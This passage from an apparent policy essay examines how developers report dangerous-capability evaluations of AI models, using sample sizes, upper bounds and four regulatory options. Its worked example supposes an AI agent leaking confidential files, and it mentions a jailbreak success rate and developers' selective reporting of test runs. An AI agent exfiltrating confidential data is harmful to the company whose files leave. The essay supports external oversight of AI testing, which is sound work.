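Sample sizes and intervals would nearly always belong in the public group, because readers need them to assess statistical power. The industry's own proposal therefore gives developers little basis for withholding them on security grounds. One exception is a result like "This jailbreak worked in 57 of 60 attempts", which is useful to an attacker who can identify the jailbreak. The Forum accepts that what is safe to publish can depend on the result.

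The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, such as after it scores zero on a test. In that case there is less to hide, and outsiders have more reason to check. But if a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

Developers may also fear delay. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, acknowledge that longer outside evaluations take up staff time and could interfere with release schedules. Reporting an existing count takes minutes, so the concern about delay applies mainly to minimum sample sizes and long outside reviews. Delay is also sometimes right, if the alternative is to release a model based on a test that couldn't have detected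 the problem.

Outside testers could also have trouble obeying a strict rule because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, limits on how many requests they can send may prevent statistically significant results. It would be unfair to demand large samples from them without requiring developers to give them enough access.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should go much further and require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that the testers have thought of all the relevant threats and brought out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate.

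Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, which would target errors that sample sizes can't reveal. But they say many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict version would probably halt frontier development, which governments have so far been unwilling to do. Regulators could require sample sizes as well, and an official can check those without deciding whether the assumptions are justified.

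### Four kinds of rule applied to the same result

Suppose a developer tests whether an AI agent will send confidential files outside a company. It writes 12 scenarios, runs each five times, sees no failures in the 60 trials, and reports a failure rate of "0%" in the system card. If all the trials are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only 12 independent observations, and the bound is 22%.

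| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or explain | State the 60 trials, the 12 scenarios and the bound, or give a reason for leaving them out | The true rate could be 5%, or as high as 22%, unless the developer gives an excuse instead |
| Full data to a regulator | Hand over all 60 transcripts and publish a summary | Perhaps only that there were no failures |
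| Outside attestation | Let an independent body inspect the scenarios and the logs | The counts, with independent confirmation |
| Decision rule: upper bound below 5% | Show that the bound is low enough before release | The model passes if the regulator counts trials and fails if it counts scenarios |

A **publish-or-explain** rule is the easiest of the four to introduce, and it resembles the NeurIPS checklist. Anyone can see whether "0 of 60" is in the report, so enforcement would need little expertise. The danger is that developers would routinely choose to explain, as many authors chose "not applicable" in 2019. A regulator could limit this by accepting only a few reasons, such as a specific security risk, and by not accepting cost as a reason to omit a count. The rule would make a weak test visible but wouldn't stop the developer from relying on it.

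If the developer gave a regulator all 60 transcripts, officials could check the grading as well as the arithmetic. If they found one failure that the grader had missed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 4.9% to 7.7%, and the developer could no longer say that the agent never failed. Officials could also see how alike the 12 scenarios were. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers already give officials fuller reports than they give the public, but the code guarantees officials only a handful of sample transcripts.

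If only officials received the counts, the public would have to trust that they had checked them. Clinical trial sponsors in the United States have to post results publicly even though the FDA may already have the full data, and AI law could similarly require the counts in the public summary. An agency would also need enough skilled staff to read the reports it received.

If the scenarios would teach people how to steal files, the developer might reasonably withhold them and publish a statement from an independent body instead, as STREAM allows for chemical and biological tests. The statement could confirm that there were 12 distinct scenarios and 60 trials, that the grading was sound, and that the developer hadn't discarded any runs. The body would need the complete logs to confirm that no runs were discarded, because a developer could otherwise run 80 trials and show it only 60 favorable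 ones.

Attestation makes the count more believable but doesn't add evidence, so the bound would still be between 5% and 22%. Attestation also depends on giving the outsiders enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If the developer can choose who attests, it may avoid the strictest candidates.

**A decision rule on the upper bound** is the only one of the four that would penalize the developer for a small sample, as the FDA's guidance on diabetes drugs once did for drug companies. With a limit of 5%, the 60 trials would pass by a tenth of a percentage point, and only if the regulator treated them as independent. With a limit of 1%, the developer would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. The rule would therefore have to define a trial, or developers would choose the definition that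 let them pass.

A pass mark also gives developers a reason to repeat a failed test. If a model's true failure rate is 5%, it has a 4.6% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure. A developer that ran ten sets of 60 would have a 38% chance of getting at least one set with no failures, and could report only that one. A decision rule therefore needs some form of registration, so that the regulator knows how many sets the developer ran.

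The rule can also fail good models. A model that fails 1% of the time, well below the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure, and a single failure would push the bound above the limit. If the developer instead planned 181 independent trials, about three times as many, the model could fail up to four times and the results would still show that its failure rate was below 5%. The same model would then pass about 96% of the time.

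Someone has to decide how much of each kind of harm is acceptable and defend that limit in public, because statistics can't determine it. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable if the agent's failures are badly formatted documents, but hardly if they are leaks of confidential files. For harms too rare to measure by testing, a regulator would have to accept other kinds of evidence or refuse the release.
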